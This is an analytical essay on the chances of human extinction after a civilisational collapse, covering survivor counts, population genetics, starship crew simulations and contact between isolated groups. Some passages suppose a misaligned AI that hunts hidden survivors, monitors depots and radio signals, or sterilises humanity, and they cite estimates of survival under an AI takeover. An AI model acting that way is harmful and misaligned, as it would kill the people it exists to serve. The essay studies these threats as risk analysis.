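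Some people are already out of reach of many disasters. A 2021 post, *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, lists government bunkers, private shelters, submarine crews and 100–200 uncontacted peoples. Surviving groups' chances would not be independent if the only habitable land left were, say, one region of Australia, but Rodriguez thinks this is extremely unlikely.

Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life, might be an exception. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a 2026 post on biosecurity, describes a worst case in which they spread through soil and dust everywhere and infect anyone who goes outside unprotected. Isolation, which protects people from a disease that passes only between people, would not protect them from one that lives in the ground.

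An AI that searches for survivors would be a common cause in a stronger sense, because the same system would be deciding the fates of separate groups. Unlike a drought, it could send the same machines from one valley to the next and use what it had learned about how people hide. Some things that help people in Rodriguez's cases would also expose them. If groups used radio or fires on high ground to find one another, the AI could find them the same way. The warehouses and fuel stations that supply survivors during the grace period would be obvious places for it to watch.

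The size of *c* depends on whether the AI is still running and still aims to kill people, and on whether it could then reach every group of survivors. To use invented figures, if the first condition had a probability of 10% and the second, given the first, 50%, *c* would be 5%. The probability of the first condition could be very low for an AI that still needed human maintainers, and close to 100% for a self-sufficient one that firmly intended to kill the survivors.

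People could also build weapons that both cause a collapse and kill the survivors, without an AI in charge. A commenter on Rodriguez's study expected most of the risk of extinction from war to come from future arsenals much deadlier than today's, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapons, and billions of drones that kill survivors even in bunkers.

### What the study leaves out

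Rodriguez excludes a second catastrophe and extinction after centuries of stagnation. She also excludes outcomes in which people survive but never recover, or live permanently under a terrible regime. Her percentages therefore don't estimate the total chance of extinction after a collapse, or of existential catastrophe. The study reassured one commenter about direct extinction, but not much about the slower routes, which had always worried them more.

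Rodriguez addressed one of them in 2022 in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, which is labelled "outdated research". In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she guessed that recovery would take at most a couple of thousand years. Wiblin suggested that the chance of an unrelated disaster killing everyone in that time might be in the single-digit percentages, and she agreed.

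That reasoning works for supervolcanoes and asteroids, which a war does not make more likely. A second attack by an AI would be less of a coincidence, because if the first had failed only partly, the system that made it, or copies of it, might still exist.

Her treatment of conflict drew the most detailed criticism. She excludes second catastrophes but discusses wars among the survivors, and it is unclear how destructive such a war must be before her estimates exclude it. She considers survivors' use of nuclear and biological weapons only in Case 2, where she argues that people who can barely feed themselves could hardly use them. A commenter replied that survivors might regain the ability to use such weapons before they had rebuilt stable governments or treaties. A milder collapse could then be more dangerous than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work.

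The arithmetic for Case 1 is also inconsistent. Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies to reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, but her calculation starts from the full 4 billion. In one example, she divides them into 400 groups of 10 million and assumes each group has a 99% chance of dying out, which gives about a 2% chance of extinction. Starting from 50 million people would leave only five such groups, and the same assumption would give a 95% chance of extinction. The mistake probably does not change her conclusion, since a 99% chance that 10 million people all die is absurdly high once the worst fighting is over, and since she finds extinction fairly unlikely even with 800,000 survivors.

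Rodriguez expects the fighting to stop when there is enough food for those who remain. Commenters objected that people also fight for power or revenge, and that two groups who both want peace may still fight if each fears the other will strike first. In the interview, she put more weight on evidence that people rarely loot or fight after tsunamis and hurricanes. In the study, she had discounted similar evidence because people in ordinary disasters expect help to come.

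Rodriguez also says she did parts of the study quickly, and she calls the whole study a first step. She reports spending 5–10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, 2–3 hours on farming after a nuclear war, and about an hour on natural shocks in Case 3. Her view of extinction depends mostly on Case 3, but the steps specific to that case took about three hours in all.

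### Later estimates

Later writers have tended to build on Rodriguez's figures instead of redoing them. Grilo combined them with Metaculus forecasts to estimate the chance of extinction from several kinds of catastrophe this century. The forecasters gave AI a 7.2% chance of killing more than 95% of people. Grilo's figures imply about a 39% chance that such a disaster would end in extinction, and the total chance of extinction from AI comes to 2.84%.

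The 39% does not seem to follow from the method as Grilo describes it. Grilo assumes that death tolls above 95% are spread evenly between 95% and 100%, so only one such disaster in 500 would kill a larger share of people than Case 3. Averaging Grilo's curves on that assumption gives about a 4% chance of extinction instead of 39%, and a total for AI of about 0.4%. Grilo also points out that the forecasts are inconsistent, because they make AI alone more likely to kill 95% of people than all causes put together.

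An even spread is a strange assumption for AI, because a system that had killed 95% of humanity and was still working might well go on to kill the survivors. Correcting the average would not fix this, because both 2.84% and 0.4% rest on estimates that Rodriguez made for disasters that stop.

Two pieces from May 2026 treat AI separately from other threats. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* argues that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that indirect routes are harder to rule out, especially those involving an AI takeover. Hutchinson (2026) argues in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that humanity could probably survive shocks that killed the vast majority of people, but that a misaligned AI might set out to kill the survivors.

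The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that if AI disempowered humanity, the species would probably last beyond 2100, with a chance of perhaps 80% or more. Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover implies a similar chance of survival, 75%. Both base their estimates on how little an AI would give up by sparing people, not on grain stores or the number of groups of survivors.

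## How many people are enough: genetics and demography

Survivors who found enough to eat, or whom an AI chose to feed, would still need to have healthy children over many generations, and a very small group may fail to do so. Rodriguez assumed that 100–1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, and RAND's Michael Vermeer thought a few thousand could. Planners of voyages to other stars have asked for as many as 44,000. These estimates mostly concern different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to.

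### Four ways a small group can fail

Inbreeding is the best-known genetic danger to a small population. Most people carry some gene variants that cause harm only when a child inherits the same one from both parents, and relatives tend to carry the same ones. Geneticists measure the danger with the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene descend from a single copy in an ancestor shared by their parents. It is 25% for the child of a brother and sister, 6.25% for the child of first cousins and about 1.6% for the child of second cousins. People in a closed group eventually run out of unrelated partners, and their descendants may become less healthy and less fertile.

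A small group also loses genetic diversity by chance, in a process called genetic drift. If only one person carries a gene variant and has no children, the variant is gone. The group may be healthy at the time, but it has less variation to help it adapt to a new disease or climate.

The third danger is chance variation in births and deaths, not genetics. If a group has only five children in a generation, the chance that all are the same sex is 1 in 16. With twenty children, it is about one in half a million. A run of early deaths can do similar harm. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a review of proposals for spacecraft that would take centuries to reach another star, describes simulations of small closed bands by the anthropologist John Moore. Larger bands lasted longer, but all of them eventually died out because they had too few people of the right age and sex to form couples.

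Finally, an epidemic or a failed harvest can kill much of a group at once. *World ships* also describes a simulation of separate villages that each began with 1,000 people and could grow to nearly 6,000. In one village, a catastrophe killed so many people of breeding age that the survivors struggled to find partners. Births fell, which made partners even harder to find, and the village collapsed. Biologists call this feedback loop an extinction vortex. Inbreeding can make it worse, since people with few potential partners have to accept closer relatives.

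### Effective population size

A head count is a poor guide to the genetic dangers, because some people have many children and others have none. Geneticists instead use the effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, every adult is equally likely to be the parent of any given child.

Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives the formula for a group with Nm men and Nf women:

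Ne = 4 × Nm × Nf / (Nm + Nf)

A group of 50 men and 50 women has an effective size of 100, but a group of 10 men and 90 women has an effective size of only 36, because the 10 men supply half the genes of the next generation. Only an extreme imbalance matters this much. A group of 30 men and 70 women still has an effective size of 84, and random differences in the number of boys and girls reduce the effective size of a group of 100 by only one on average.

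Unequal family sizes usually do more damage. Let φ stand for the variance in the number of children per adult, divided by the average number. In a population of constant size, the ratio of effective size to the number of adults, N, is then roughly

Ne / N ≈ 2 / (1 + φ)

If chance alone decides who has children, φ is 1 and the effective size equals the number of adults. If φ is 4, the effective size of 100 adults is 40, about the same as if there were nine women for every man. If every adult has exactly two children, φ is 0 and the effective size is nearly double the number of adults. A group that spreads births equally can therefore lose diversity at about half the rate expected by chance, without adding people.

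The share of its original diversity that a group keeps after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

"Diversity" here means the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the group differ. The table uses 25-year generations.

| Effective size | Kept after 10 generations (250 years) | Kept after 40 generations (1,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 87% | 57% |
| 50 | 90% | 67% |
| 100 | 95% | 82% |
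| 500 | 99% | 96% |

Average inbreeding rises as genetic diversity falls. After ten generations at an effective population size of 50, the average person has an inbreeding coefficient of about 10%, higher than that of a child of first cousins.

How long a group stays small matters as much as how small it gets. A group that starts with an effective size of 10 and doubles every generation keeps about 90% of its genetic diversity after ten generations, the same as a group that stays at 50 throughout. By then the growing group is so large that it has almost stopped losing diversity. Doubling takes about four surviving children per woman, which would be hard after a collapse, though many farming families have had more.

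### Fifty, five hundred and several thousand

In 1980, the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Conservation biologists still use it. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, explains that an effective size of 50 limits the rise in inbreeding to 1% per generation, while 500 should preserve enough variation for the population to adapt to new conditions.

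Richard Frankham and colleagues later proposed doubling both numbers. They argued that a wild population needs an effective size of 100 to limit its loss of fitness to 10% over five generations, and 1,000 to keep its ability to adapt. Other biologists, including Jamieson and Allendorf, think the original numbers are sufficient, according to *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of British otters.

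Falling below the threshold in either version of the rule does not mean a population will die out. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* puts the effective population size of Swedish Mountain cattle at around 130 and notes that hardly any livestock breed reaches 1,000. These breeds persist because farmers feed them, treat their illnesses and choose their mates, and people can do most of this for one another.

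Planning for survivors requires converting these effective sizes into numbers of people. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites Frankham's estimate that effective size is about a tenth of the head count in 102 species. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 would require about 5,000 people. Waples argues that some of these low ratios are artefacts of how researchers average fluctuating population sizes. In one worked example, the effective size is 40% of the number of adults in every generation, but dividing one kind of average by another makes it look like 11%. If 40% were right for a group of survivors, an effective size of 500 would require only 1,250 adults.

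Other biologists have estimated how many animals a population needs to survive all the dangers combined, including bad weather and bad luck. According to the fish study, Reed and colleagues found a median of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316 across 102 vertebrate populations. A 2007 review by Traill and colleagues also found a median of several thousand across species. These results have encouraged the idea of a universal minimum of about 5,000.

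A median is weak support for a universal number, since half of the populations had an estimate below it. The estimates also depend on the time span and probability of survival chosen, as any minimum viable population does. The ecologist Mark Schwartz raises a more practical objection in a reviewer's report published with *On the brink between extinction and persistence*. If managers have an official minimum, they may let a population fall to it, and a mistake at that point has severe consequences. The objection would apply equally to a government deciding how many shelter places to pay for.

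People also differ from the average vertebrate in ways that both help and hurt their chances of survival. They store food, nurse the sick and can keep track of who is related to whom. But they take well over a decade to mature and usually have one baby at a time, so their numbers recover slowly after a disaster. The animal figures are a reason to plan for thousands of people rather than hundreds, but they cannot show that a group of 2,000 would fail.

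### Models of settlers in space

The most detailed estimates of how many people are enough come from proposals to send humans to other planets and stars. A starship's crew is like an isolated group of survivors because nobody new will ever join it. The proposed crews range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands.

Moore's estimate was one of the lowest, though reports of it differ. Hein and colleagues give it as 80–150 people for a voyage of several centuries, while Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017) reports 150–180 people for 200 years. Moore's plan was to send young, childless couples who would delay having children until late in the woman's fertile years. The travellers would eventually return to Earth, where their descendants could marry into a large population again. When Marin simulated a crew of 150 under these rules, the crew became unhealthily inbred and shrank to about 50 people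 within 200 years.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, found that even fewer people, 98, could supply a healthy crew for a much longer journey of 6,300 years. In each simulated year, their program determines who dies, pairs men and women of the permitted ages at random, rejects pairs who are too closely related and calculates whether the others conceive. The ship holds 500 people. While fewer than 450 are aboard, women may have three children on average. Once the crew reaches 450, no new pregnancies may begin until somebody dies. In the main runs, women could have children only between the ages of 32 and 40.

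Marin and Beluffi simulated 100 voyages for each crew size. With 50 people, about half the voyages succeeded. With 68, the success rate was 94–98%, and with 98 every voyage succeeded. In a sample of ten voyages that started with 60 people, three failed, all within the first thousand years. A plague that killed 30% of the crew in year 2500 did little harm to a voyage's chances, because by then any surviving crew had nearly filled the ship.

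The birth rule mattered more than the starting size of the crew. Under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out a tenth of the way into the journey, and a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. Some women are infertile and some children die young, so two births per woman are too few to replace the people who die, and a larger crew only delays extinction.

The result for 98 people needs some caution. The program must have excluded only fairly recent relatives, although Marin and Beluffi say that these voyages allowed no inbreeding. Ten generations back, a family tree has 1,024 places for ancestors and only 98 founders to fill them. If the crew's effective size stayed at 450 for 175 generations, it would keep about 82% of its diversity by the formula above, a real but hardly fatal loss. Marin and Beluffi left out mutation, selection and drift, and they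 call 98 a lower limit. A hundred successes in a hundred voyages are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a starship should leave with 14,000–44,000 people. Smith wanted at least 10,000 to arrive, a number close to the long-term breeding population of our species, and added an allowance for genetic drift and a serious disaster on the way. A large margin is sensible because people in a starship cannot move elsewhere after a disaster. The target of 10,000 is harder to justify, because we cannot infer from the size of past human populations how small they could safely have been.

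Smith also gave much lower figures for less demanding aims. In simulations that considered only births, deaths and the search for partners, about 2,000 people could last for some centuries. Smith wrote that a group of more than about 100 would avoid some of the main problems of small populations over that period. *World ships*, a later review by Smith, Marin, Hein and another colleague, calls Moore's numbers probably too low and the upper end of Smith's too high. It suggests a ship with eight villages and about 4,000 people in total. It compares these villages to early farming villages, which averaged 1,088 inhabitants in its list. People in the farming villages could trade with and marry their neighbours from other villages, so the comparison does not show that 1,000 people can manage alone.

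Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimates how many people a settlement needs to do all the work of staying alive. One person alone on Mars would not have enough time to produce air, grow food, smelt metal and repair everything. Members of a larger group can specialise and share buildings and machines, so each activity takes less of each person's time. Salotti divides the time a lone settler would need for each activity by a "sharing factor", n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α depends on the activity. With an illustrative α of 0.5, each person in a group of 100 would spend a tenth as long on an activity as a lone settler. Salotti then adds up the time for all the activities and finds that 110 is the smallest number of settlers who would have enough working time to survive on Mars.

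That number is close to Marin and Beluffi's 98 only by coincidence, because it depends on rough assumptions about Martian industry and ignores how closely the settlers are related. *Mars Colonization*, a 2018 review, cites an estimate of at least 5,000 people for long-term survival on another world, about 45 times as many. Survivors on Earth would have the advantage of breathable air. But mission planners would choose the Martian settlers and equip them with modern tools, while the survivors of a catastrophe would be whoever happened to be in the right place, and a hundred of them might include no midwife and nobody who had grown a crop.

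### When births stop

A group's future depends at least as much on its birth rate as on its size. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) apply this to the whole world and conclude that humans could be extinct by 2394 even without a catastrophe.

The projection uses the world's population by age in 2019 and 2024 to calculate the share of each age group that survived those five years, and assumes these shares will stay the same. It estimates births from the number of children under five per adult aged 15 to 44. That ratio fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and the projection assumes it will keep falling by 7.5% every five years.

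| Year | Projected world population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

The calculation shows what would happen if a trend continued for 370 years, but it gives almost no reason to expect that it will. By 2124, the birth ratio would be about a fifth of today's, equivalent to roughly half a child per woman. In the model, nobody responds to the shrinking population, and families who want many children never become a larger share of it. Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that their projection does not account for uncertainty.

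They do not estimate a minimum viable population either. They say that wars, plagues and asteroids would leave "small numbers of scattered survivors that will ultimately result in zero people", but give no argument for this. It would follow if the survivors kept having too few children, but nothing in the study shows that they would.

Their second projection is more relevant to AI. If all births had stopped in 2024, nobody under 65 would be left by 2089, and the last person would die by about 2134. This gives a timetable for extinction through infertility, which Critch and Tsimerman left out of their scenarios. If an AI sterilised everyone, humanity could die out in about a century without any further action by the AI. However, people would notice within a year and would have roughly 45 years to find a cure before the youngest women reached menopause. Any isolated group that escaped sterilisation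 could still have children.

### Founders and bottlenecks

Some large modern populations descend from very few people. The best-known case is the Ashkenazi Jews, for whom Rodriguez gives about 350 founders. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* (Waldman, Backenroth and colleagues, 2022) improved on earlier estimates by using DNA from the teeth of 33 people buried in Erfurt in the fourteenth century.

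Waldman and colleagues estimated an effective size of about 1,563 for some 20 generations, starting around 1,000 years ago, using a model of one uniform population. This model fitted modern genomes but not the medieval ones, which showed a more severe bottleneck (a period of small population size). A model with two groups fitted both. In that model, one group had an effective size of about 627 (95% interval 355 to 958) for 22 generations and contributed about half of the modern gene pool. The researchers warn that other models might fit as well.

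All of these are effective sizes, so the actual populations were probably larger. By the formula, even an effective size of 350 for 20 generations would preserve about 97% of the original diversity. The harm came from particular variants that became common by chance. Eight of the 33 people from Erfurt carried variants that still cause disease in Ashkenazi Jews. Survivors of a collapse could not screen for such variants before having children, as couples can today, but the Ashkenazi population had grown for centuries before screening existed.

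Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors' breeding population had fallen to about 1,280 individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed there for about 117,000 years. If this were true, it would be strong evidence that a small population can last. At 24 years to a generation, the bottleneck would have lasted nearly 4,900 generations and erased about 85% of the original genetic diversity, not counting any new variation from mutation.

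The bottleneck that Hu and colleagues found in human ancestry 900,000 years ago probably did not happen. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, point out that Hu and colleagues found it in African populations but not in others. Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so they share the same ancestors from 900,000 years ago, and a crash at that time should show up in both. Deng and colleagues then simulated genomes from a population history with only a mild decline. Two established methods recovered roughly the right history, but Hu and colleagues' method inferred a sudden, severe bottleneck.

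Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. The fossils also give the claim little support. A researcher quoted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* would have expected severe worldwide effects to leave more of a gap in the fossil record everywhere. Our ancestors may still have gone through a different bottleneck. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* infers that modern humans descend from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and later mixed, and that one of them shrank sharply after the separation.

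Recoveries like that of the Ashkenazi Jews show that a population can survive a bottleneck, but not how often this happens. Living people carry DNA only from groups that left descendants, so their genomes would look the same even if nine out of ten small groups had died out. Records of isolated groups, including both those that failed and those that lasted, are better evidence of how often small populations survive.

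### Which number answers which question

| Question | Rough answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can a group avoid serious inbreeding for a few generations? | An effective size of 50–100 | Franklin's rule and its revision |
| Can it keep its ability to adapt in the long run? | An effective size of 500–1,000 | Franklin's rule and its revision |
| Can it last for millennia if it manages its births strictly? | 98 people, as a lower limit | Marin and Beluffi |
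| Can it do all the work needed to live on Mars? | 110 people | Salotti |
| Can its members keep finding partners for some centuries? | About 2,000 people | Smith's simulations |
| Will 10,000 people be left after centuries and a disaster? | 14,000–44,000 people | Smith |
| How many adults did the typical vertebrate population need? | 5,816 | Reed and colleagues |

Rodriguez's range of 100–1,000 is a reasonable answer to the first question. An effective size of 100 corresponds to 250 adults if the ratio of effective to actual population size is 40%, and to 1,000 individuals if it is 10%. Rodriguez's range would be an optimistic answer to the second question. Vermeer's few thousand people might be enough for both.

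A group that falls below any of these numbers can still survive. Franklin's rule sets an acceptable rate of genetic loss, and a group that exceeds the rate for two or three generations and then grows will recover from most of the harm. In Marin and Beluffi's simulations, a group of 50 had about an even chance of lasting 6,300 years. Rodriguez counted any fall below the minimum as extinction, though some groups would survive it, so she concludes that her extinction estimates are upper bounds. That is right as far as genetics goes, but a group of 500 can also starve or die in an epidemic, and 800 people scattered across the world in pairs would have worse prospects than 800 in one valley. Rodriguez puts the turning point for extinction at 8,000–80,000 survivors, far above her genetic minimum, because she expects hunger and natural shocks to cause most of the deaths.

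Small groups do best when they can grow quickly and find partners elsewhere, and an AI still hunting people could prevent both. A group in hiding might have to stay small, avoid travel and farm only as much land as it could conceal. At an effective size of 50, it would lose a third of its genetic diversity in a thousand years, although the AI would probably find it long before then. An AI that wanted to keep captive humans alive could treat their diseases and arrange their births better than any starship crew could, so it might need fewer than the 98 people estimated for a starship.

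## Contact between groups: evidence from isolated peoples

A group too small to survive alone may survive if it has neighbours. Neighbours can provide marriage partners, teach skills the group lacks, trade, and send food or seed after a flood or a failed harvest. They can also bring disease, or attack. Islands and other remote places offer some evidence about how much contact a small group needs.

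### Marriage partners from outside

A small amount of contact prevents most of the genetic harm of isolation. Conservation biologists have long used the one-migrant-per-generation rule, under which a small population stays genetically connected to the rest of its species if about one outsider joins it and breeds in each generation. For people, that means one outsider marrying into the group roughly every 25 years.

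The rule comes from a model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which many groups of equal size exchange members at random. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, give its main result:

FST ≈ 1 / (4Nm + 1)

FST measures how different the groups have become. It is 0 when they all have the same mix of gene variants and 1 when each group has only one variant of each gene left. N is the effective size of each group and m is the share of the group that arrives from elsewhere each generation, so Nm is the number of migrants.

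| Migrants per generation | FST | Share of the whole network's diversity found in an average group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 98% |

The number of migrants a group needs hardly depends on its size. One migrant is 2% of a group of 50 and only 0.2% of a group of 500, but the larger group also loses genetic diversity ten times more slowly. *Migration and inbreeding* quotes Wright's original passage from 1931, which gave an even lower number, one individual every other generation.

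Later biologists have raised the figure of one migrant per generation. Mills and Allendorf (1996), in *The One-Migrant-per-Generation Rule in Conservation and Management*, call one migrant a desirable minimum and suggest between 1 and 10. Vucetich and Waite (2000), in *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management*, found that about 60% of 44 animal populations fluctuated enough in size to need more than 10. The number of survivors after a catastrophe would fluctuate too, so ten newcomers per generation, or one every two and a half years, seems a safer target.

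Whitlock and McCauley's own complaint is about biologists who measure FST and work backwards to the number of migrants. But the rule depends on the same assumptions, and several of them would fail after a collapse:

- Migrants mostly come from nearby. Neighbouring groups tend to be related already, so the same number of migrants leaves distant groups much more different than the formula predicts.
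- Some groups die out, and a few people from elsewhere resettle the place. Each new start with a handful of founders usually pushes the groups further apart.
- Migrants may not have children, in which case they add nothing genetically.
- The formula describes where the groups end up after a very long time. With an effective size of 100 and one migrant per generation, it takes about 28 generations, or 700 years, to get halfway there.

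The last of these helps survivors, because a group that had only just lost touch with the others would stay diverse for a long time. Newcomers can also do more good than the formula suggests, since their children with inbred locals are often healthier than the children of two locals. But exchange cannot restore genetic variants that the whole network has lost. Ten groups of 50 that freely exchange partners are roughly equivalent to one group of 500. If only three of those groups survive, they are roughly equivalent to one group of 150.

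Hunter-gatherers may have been able to live on Malta for so long only because they had contact with other groups. They used the island for at least a thousand years, from about 8,500 to 7,500 years ago. Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues (2026), in *Life on the edge*, used the climate of the time and the population densities of recent foraging peoples to estimate how many people the island could have fed. Their highest estimate was 144–170. They conclude that only repeated sea crossings of 80 kilometres or more can explain such a long occupation.

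They base this conclusion on a comparison of their estimate with Frankham's long-term threshold, an effective size of 1,000, but a group can fall below that threshold without dying out. Even at an effective size of 50, the Maltese would have kept about two-thirds of their diversity over the millennium. Bad years and unlucky runs of births seem a greater danger to 150 people, and that danger makes the voyages plausible. Blinkhorn and colleagues also suggest that people may have come only for a season, or settled the island several separate times, in which case new arrivals would have replaced the islanders rather than sustained them.

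### Whether scattered groups would find one another

Rodriguez asked how far people would have to travel to meet if a catastrophe left 800,000 survivors spread across the world. To expect to find another group, a band of 10 would have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire, and a group of 100 would have to cross one the size of the San Francisco Bay Area.

If 8,000 groups of 100 people were spread evenly over Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, each group would have about 18,600 square kilometres to itself. Neighbouring groups would be around 140 kilometres apart, which is about a week's walk at 20 kilometres a day. But someone who didn't know which way to walk, and who noticed any sign of people within a kilometre on either side, would need more than a year at that pace to search the whole 18,600 square kilometres.

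Rodriguez made three simplifying assumptions and stated which way each one biases the result.

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Survivors can travel and want to meet | Contact is less likely than estimated |
| Survivors are evenly spread | Contact is probably less likely, but groups are probably larger |
| No seas or mountains are in the way | Contact is less likely than estimated |

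All three make contact look easier than it would be, though the second is debatable. Survivors would gather near water, roads and cities, where Rodriguez expects groups to meet sooner. Most people might therefore find neighbours faster than she estimates, while a few outlying bands might never find any.

She thinks survivors would also have cars for a while, could light fires on high ground, and might get radios working. According to the book she quotes, prisoners in the Second World War built radios from razor blades, pencil graphite and cigarette-packet lining. Those radios could only receive, so survivors who copied them would still need someone else to have a working transmitter.

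She worries most that groups might avoid one another for fear of disease or violence. She considers this quite likely for months or years, but extremely unlikely to last a generation among thousands of groups, because the fear would fade and people would want the benefits of a larger community. Her reasoning seems right for a disease that dies out once it runs out of people to infect, but less convincing for groups that had fought each other.

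### What the Tasmanians forgot, or didn't

Isolated groups may lose skills as well as gene variants. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) makes the best-known argument for this, using Tasmania as its example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and its people had no outside contact until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. By then they had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and fishing nets.

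In Henrich's model, every learner copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. A large group is more likely to include somebody who does better. In each generation, the average level of skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. The skill decays if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). Keeping the skill takes about 620 learners when α is seven times β, about 1,670 when it is eight times β, and about 4,550 when it is nine times β. A group that shrank from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would therefore keep a fairly simple skill but could slowly lose a harder one. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill, out of a population of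 4,000.

Some of the archaeology fits. Bone tools became rarer over the millennia and disappeared about 3,500 years ago, although stone tools improved slightly. Henrich also compares the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate and stayed in touch with the mainland. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute nearly all of this. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. The loss of fishing is also doubtful, as Henrich acknowledges, because the ancient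 fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. The two papers also describe the boats differently, as "seaworthy" canoes in one and crude rafts towed by swimmers in the other.

The model itself has also drawn criticism. If children learn only from their parents, or everyone copies whatever is most common, group size makes no difference to skill. People can make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more. Six of eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations for complex technology found that population size had no effect.

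Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that learning only from parents is an extreme case. If people sometimes copy the most skilled person, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. They also object that four of the six negative studies counted everyone in a population, when the theory is about how many people share information. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody has a record of who learned from whom in the past. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

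Tasmania is weak evidence that isolation destroys skills, and much better evidence that a few thousand people can live for ten thousand years without outside contact. Even on Henrich's account, people lost skills over thousands of years, and the population survived.

Survivors of a modern collapse might lose skills much faster, because each of them would know only a small part of their society's knowledge. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* applies a model of this problem to the Norse farmers who settled Greenland in 986 and disappeared near the end of the fifteenth century. At their peak they numbered several thousand, which may have been too few to keep up a society of specialists once they lost touch with other Norse. The Inuit, whose work was less specialised, may have managed better in small groups. Historians have many other explanations for the end of Norse Greenland,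 so this is only a suggestion, but a group with one doctor and one electrician would have the same difficulty keeping up specialised skills.

Losing some skills also makes it harder to recover others. Henrich cites early twentieth-century fieldwork on the Torres Islands in the Pacific, where people had apparently lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Their bamboo catamarans were too flimsy to leave the island group, so they could no longer visit anyone who might have taught them. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes but were gradually relearning how.

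### How much contact keeps skills alive

More contact is not always better for learning. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, describes experiments and simulations in which partly connected groups made more progress than fully connected ones. When everyone can see everyone else's work, people tend to settle on the same solution. Groups in only occasional contact develop different solutions and can later combine them.

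*Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* describes a simulation in which fully connected networks took about 65% longer to combine discoveries than partly connected ones of the same size. In the smallest population, of 64, networks with few links did best. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which successive generations of participants made paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four, possibly because having more planes to study overloaded people's memories.

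Most of this work is about invention, whereas survivors would at first need to hold on to what they already knew. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulates Central African hunter-gatherers, whose situation is closer to theirs. In the simulation, camps kept useful skills through hard times as long as they adopted practices from distant camps at least as fast as they lost their own. Occasional visits may be enough, particularly if the visitor stays long enough to teach.

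### Explorers who starved among people who didn't

Contact is most valuable with people who already know how to live in a place. Rodriguez takes several examples from Henrich's later book, *The Secret of Our Success*, including the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 fit and well-supplied men became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died where Inuit had hunted for millennia. The Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes and which sea ice was old enough to have lost most of its salt and could be melted for drinking water.

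Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861. One of the few foods available was nardoo, which gradually drains the body of vitamin B1 unless it is prepared correctly. Local people knew the method, which takes several steps that others would be unlikely to guess. Rodriguez writes that the whole expedition perished, but John King, who was with Burke and Wills at the end, survived because Aboriginal people took him in and fed him.

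*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises the book's wider claim that people can live in so many habitats because of what they inherit from earlier generations, not because they are individually clever. For survivors, this means that ten groups of stranded office workers might learn little from one another, but one family of subsistence farmers could teach them all enough to survive. However, the explorers were in unusually harsh places, deserts and sea ice, whereas most survivors of a collapse would start on land where crops grow, with tools and books around them.

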